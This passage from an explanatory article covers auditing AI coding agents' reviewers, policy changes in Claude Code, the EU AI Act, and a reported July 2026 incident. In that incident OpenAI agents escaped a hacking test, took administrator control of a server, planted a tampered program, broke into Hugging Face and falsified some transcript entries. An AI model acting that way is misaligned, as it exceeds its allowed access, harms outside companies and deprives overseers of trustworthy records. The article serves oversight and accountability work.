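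According to IT Brief UK, the monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported independently, along with others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the result is little evidence that the monitor catches subtler misbehaviour. OpenAI concedes it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary use.

To limit how much of their colleagues' work people see, reviewers read only the sessions that the monitor flags. This makes any misses harder to find, because nobody reads a random sample of the remaining sessions. A company could compromise by reading a small sample of them with names and secrets removed, after telling employees that it does so.

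### Changes to the policy are decisions too

A single change to a rule can affect more actions than thousands of individual decisions, so the review should cover rule changes as well. Claude Code's treatment of pushes to a repository's default branch, usually called "main", shows why. Anthropic documents two changes, in versions 2.1.203 and 2.1.211:

| Push | Before 2.1.203 | 2.1.203 to 2.1.210 | From 2.1.211 |
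|---|---|---|---|
| A spelling correction to the default branch | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Code copied from another repository, to the default branch | Blocked | Blocked because it comes from outside | Not blocked for that reason alone |
| A build change that would send a secret to a new destination, on a branch the agent created | Outside this check | Outside this check | Blocked unless the developer named that effect |

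The last row shows that version 2.1.211 also tightened the policy. It allowed pushes to nearly all branches, but checked the contents of every push instead of only those to the default branch. Branches whose names suggest a release, such as "production", still get separate treatment.

Suppose a developer complains in the autumn that auto mode blocked a spelling correction in the spring. The block looks like a reviewer error under the current rules, but the reviewer correctly applied the rules in force at the time, which were too strict. An auditor can't tell whether the reviewer or the policy was at fault unless the record of the block includes the version of the rules that applied.

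Trends can mislead in the same way. A company's blocked pushes could fall from 40 a month to 2 after an update even if its agents were no more careful than before.

A complete record includes the reviewing model as well as the program's version number, because Anthropic can change the model from its own servers.

Companies can also take on policy changes without deciding to. According to Anthropic, a rule list that includes the marker for the built-in rules picks up Anthropic's changes with each release. Without the marker, the list stays as the company wrote it, so it also misses improvements. A company that keeps the marker should compare the printed rules before and after each update. If it preferred how pushes were handled before, it can add a fixed rule that makes Claude Code ask a person before every push, whatever the reviewer would decide.

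Some changes start on a developer's own machine. The command `/auto-mode-setup` drafts a description of the developer's trusted systems, partly from the servers and storage that the agent used in recent sessions. The developer accepts or discards the whole draft, and can edit individual entries only afterwards. If the agent had contacted a server it shouldn't have, that server could in principle appear in the draft, and a hurried developer might approve it with the rest. The saved description also omits the marker, so later changes to Anthropic's built-in description won't reach that developer.

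For each change, the company should record who made it, the old and new wording, the reason, and the result of a test on past actions, both dangerous and legitimate.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran without the automated reviewers that OpenAI uses in its products, so the incident doesn't show how well those reviewers work. But the two investigations published in August show how much people can reconstruct from agents' records.

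OpenAI's technical report explains how matching records connected its investigation with Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to a break-in, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the third company. Either company would have had much more difficulty making the connection alone.

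METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents did in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

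However, the records had serious gaps. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had restarted.

Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so the recorded command wasn't the one that ran. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments with this, but they note that successful tampering might not be visible in a transcript. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board's records in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out. Agents had held administrator access to the system that ran the board before OpenAI copied it.

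These gaps limit what a negative finding can prove. For example, OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run a tampered program the agents had planted on the package server. The strength of that finding depends on whether the surviving records would have captured such a run.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A company that uses a model to label its own samples should expect similar errors and have people check part of the work. It should preferably use a different model from the one under review.

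People can read a record without anyone acting on it, as happened in the weeks before the break-in. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the agents' activity on the package server, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI saved a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. The tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood what the communication between agents meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

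The break-in might not have happened if the rules had required the test to stop after any unauthorised internet access and stay stopped until a named person restarted it. This is easier to see in hindsight, as OpenAI also says of the early signals.

Outsiders can't fully judge how OpenAI handled those warnings, because METR's investigation didn't cover its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future independent investigations to also look for causes in a model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

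### Dividing responsibility for a wrong decision

Nobody can discipline a model or recover damages from it, so people and companies have to answer for what it allows and blocks. A reasonable principle is to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the outcome and knew enough to do so. The table applies this principle to three outcomes. Legal liability may differ because it depends on contracts and national law.

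| Outcome | Developer | Organisation | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer allows a harmful action** | Answers for careless instructions and for allow rules they wrote | Answers for the access it gave the agent, and for missing deny rules and backups | Answers for the reviewer's misses and for overstating what it catches |
| **The reviewer blocks a legitimate action** | Supplies missing permission and reports the error | Describes its trusted systems and corrects rules that keep failing | Answers for bad default rules, faulty updates and unhelpful reasons |
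| **A developer overrides a correct block** | Answers for the decision if the notice made the effect clear | Answers for letting one person approve irreversible actions alone | Answers for notices that hide the action and for overrides that allow more than the developer approved |

Suppose a developer overrides a block and the agent deletes three branches, one of which a colleague still needed. If the block notice named all three branches, the developer is mainly responsible. If it showed only the agent's summary, "Remove stale branches", the vendor shares the blame because it asked the developer to approve a command without showing it. The organisation is also partly to blame if it could have protected the branch on the Git server and didn't.

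Anthropic writes that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the customer's systems, and suggests reporting false positives with the `/feedback` command or having an administrator describe those systems. That is fair when the reviewer has no information showing that a server belongs to the customer, but the vendor is responsible for false blocks that occur because an update makes the reviewer block what it allowed the day before.

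Vendors also ask users to accept responsibility explicitly. Claude Code does this in a dialog the first time a developer starts an interactive session in bypass mode, which runs actions without permission checks. It saves the answer and doesn't ask again. The developer has clearly chosen to work without a reviewer, but one click may not show that they understood what the agent could reach. Employers can disable the mode centrally, so they also make a choice when they leave it available on machines with access to production data.

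### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main duties on logs and oversight fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Four articles set out these duties, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

| Article | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
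| 14 | Provider | People must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and delayed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law regulates.

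An agent that writes and tests ordinary software is generally not high-risk, so none of the four articles applies to it. Annex III covers particular uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. If a bank's developers use Codex to write a credit-scoring program, the program may be high-risk, but that alone doesn't make Codex high-risk.

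The answer changes if the agent does the regulated work itself, for example if a bank uses one to score loan applicants or an electricity company uses one as a safety component in running its grid. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider, and would then have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

An employer could also create a high-risk system by having a model use the audit log to evaluate developers' performance. That model would probably fall under the employment category, even though the coding agent doesn't. The European Commission's *Article 26* notes that deployers who use high-risk systems in the workplace must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

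According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. This exemption doesn't cover a freelancer's paid work. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems, unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems.

Where the AI Act does apply, Article 26, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer therefore can't cite the Act to justify keeping every prompt and command indefinitely. This duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a company should agree with its vendor on which of them keeps the reviewer's input and for how long.

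Borderline cases may become clearer once the Commission finishes its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. In July 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss described them as a draft.
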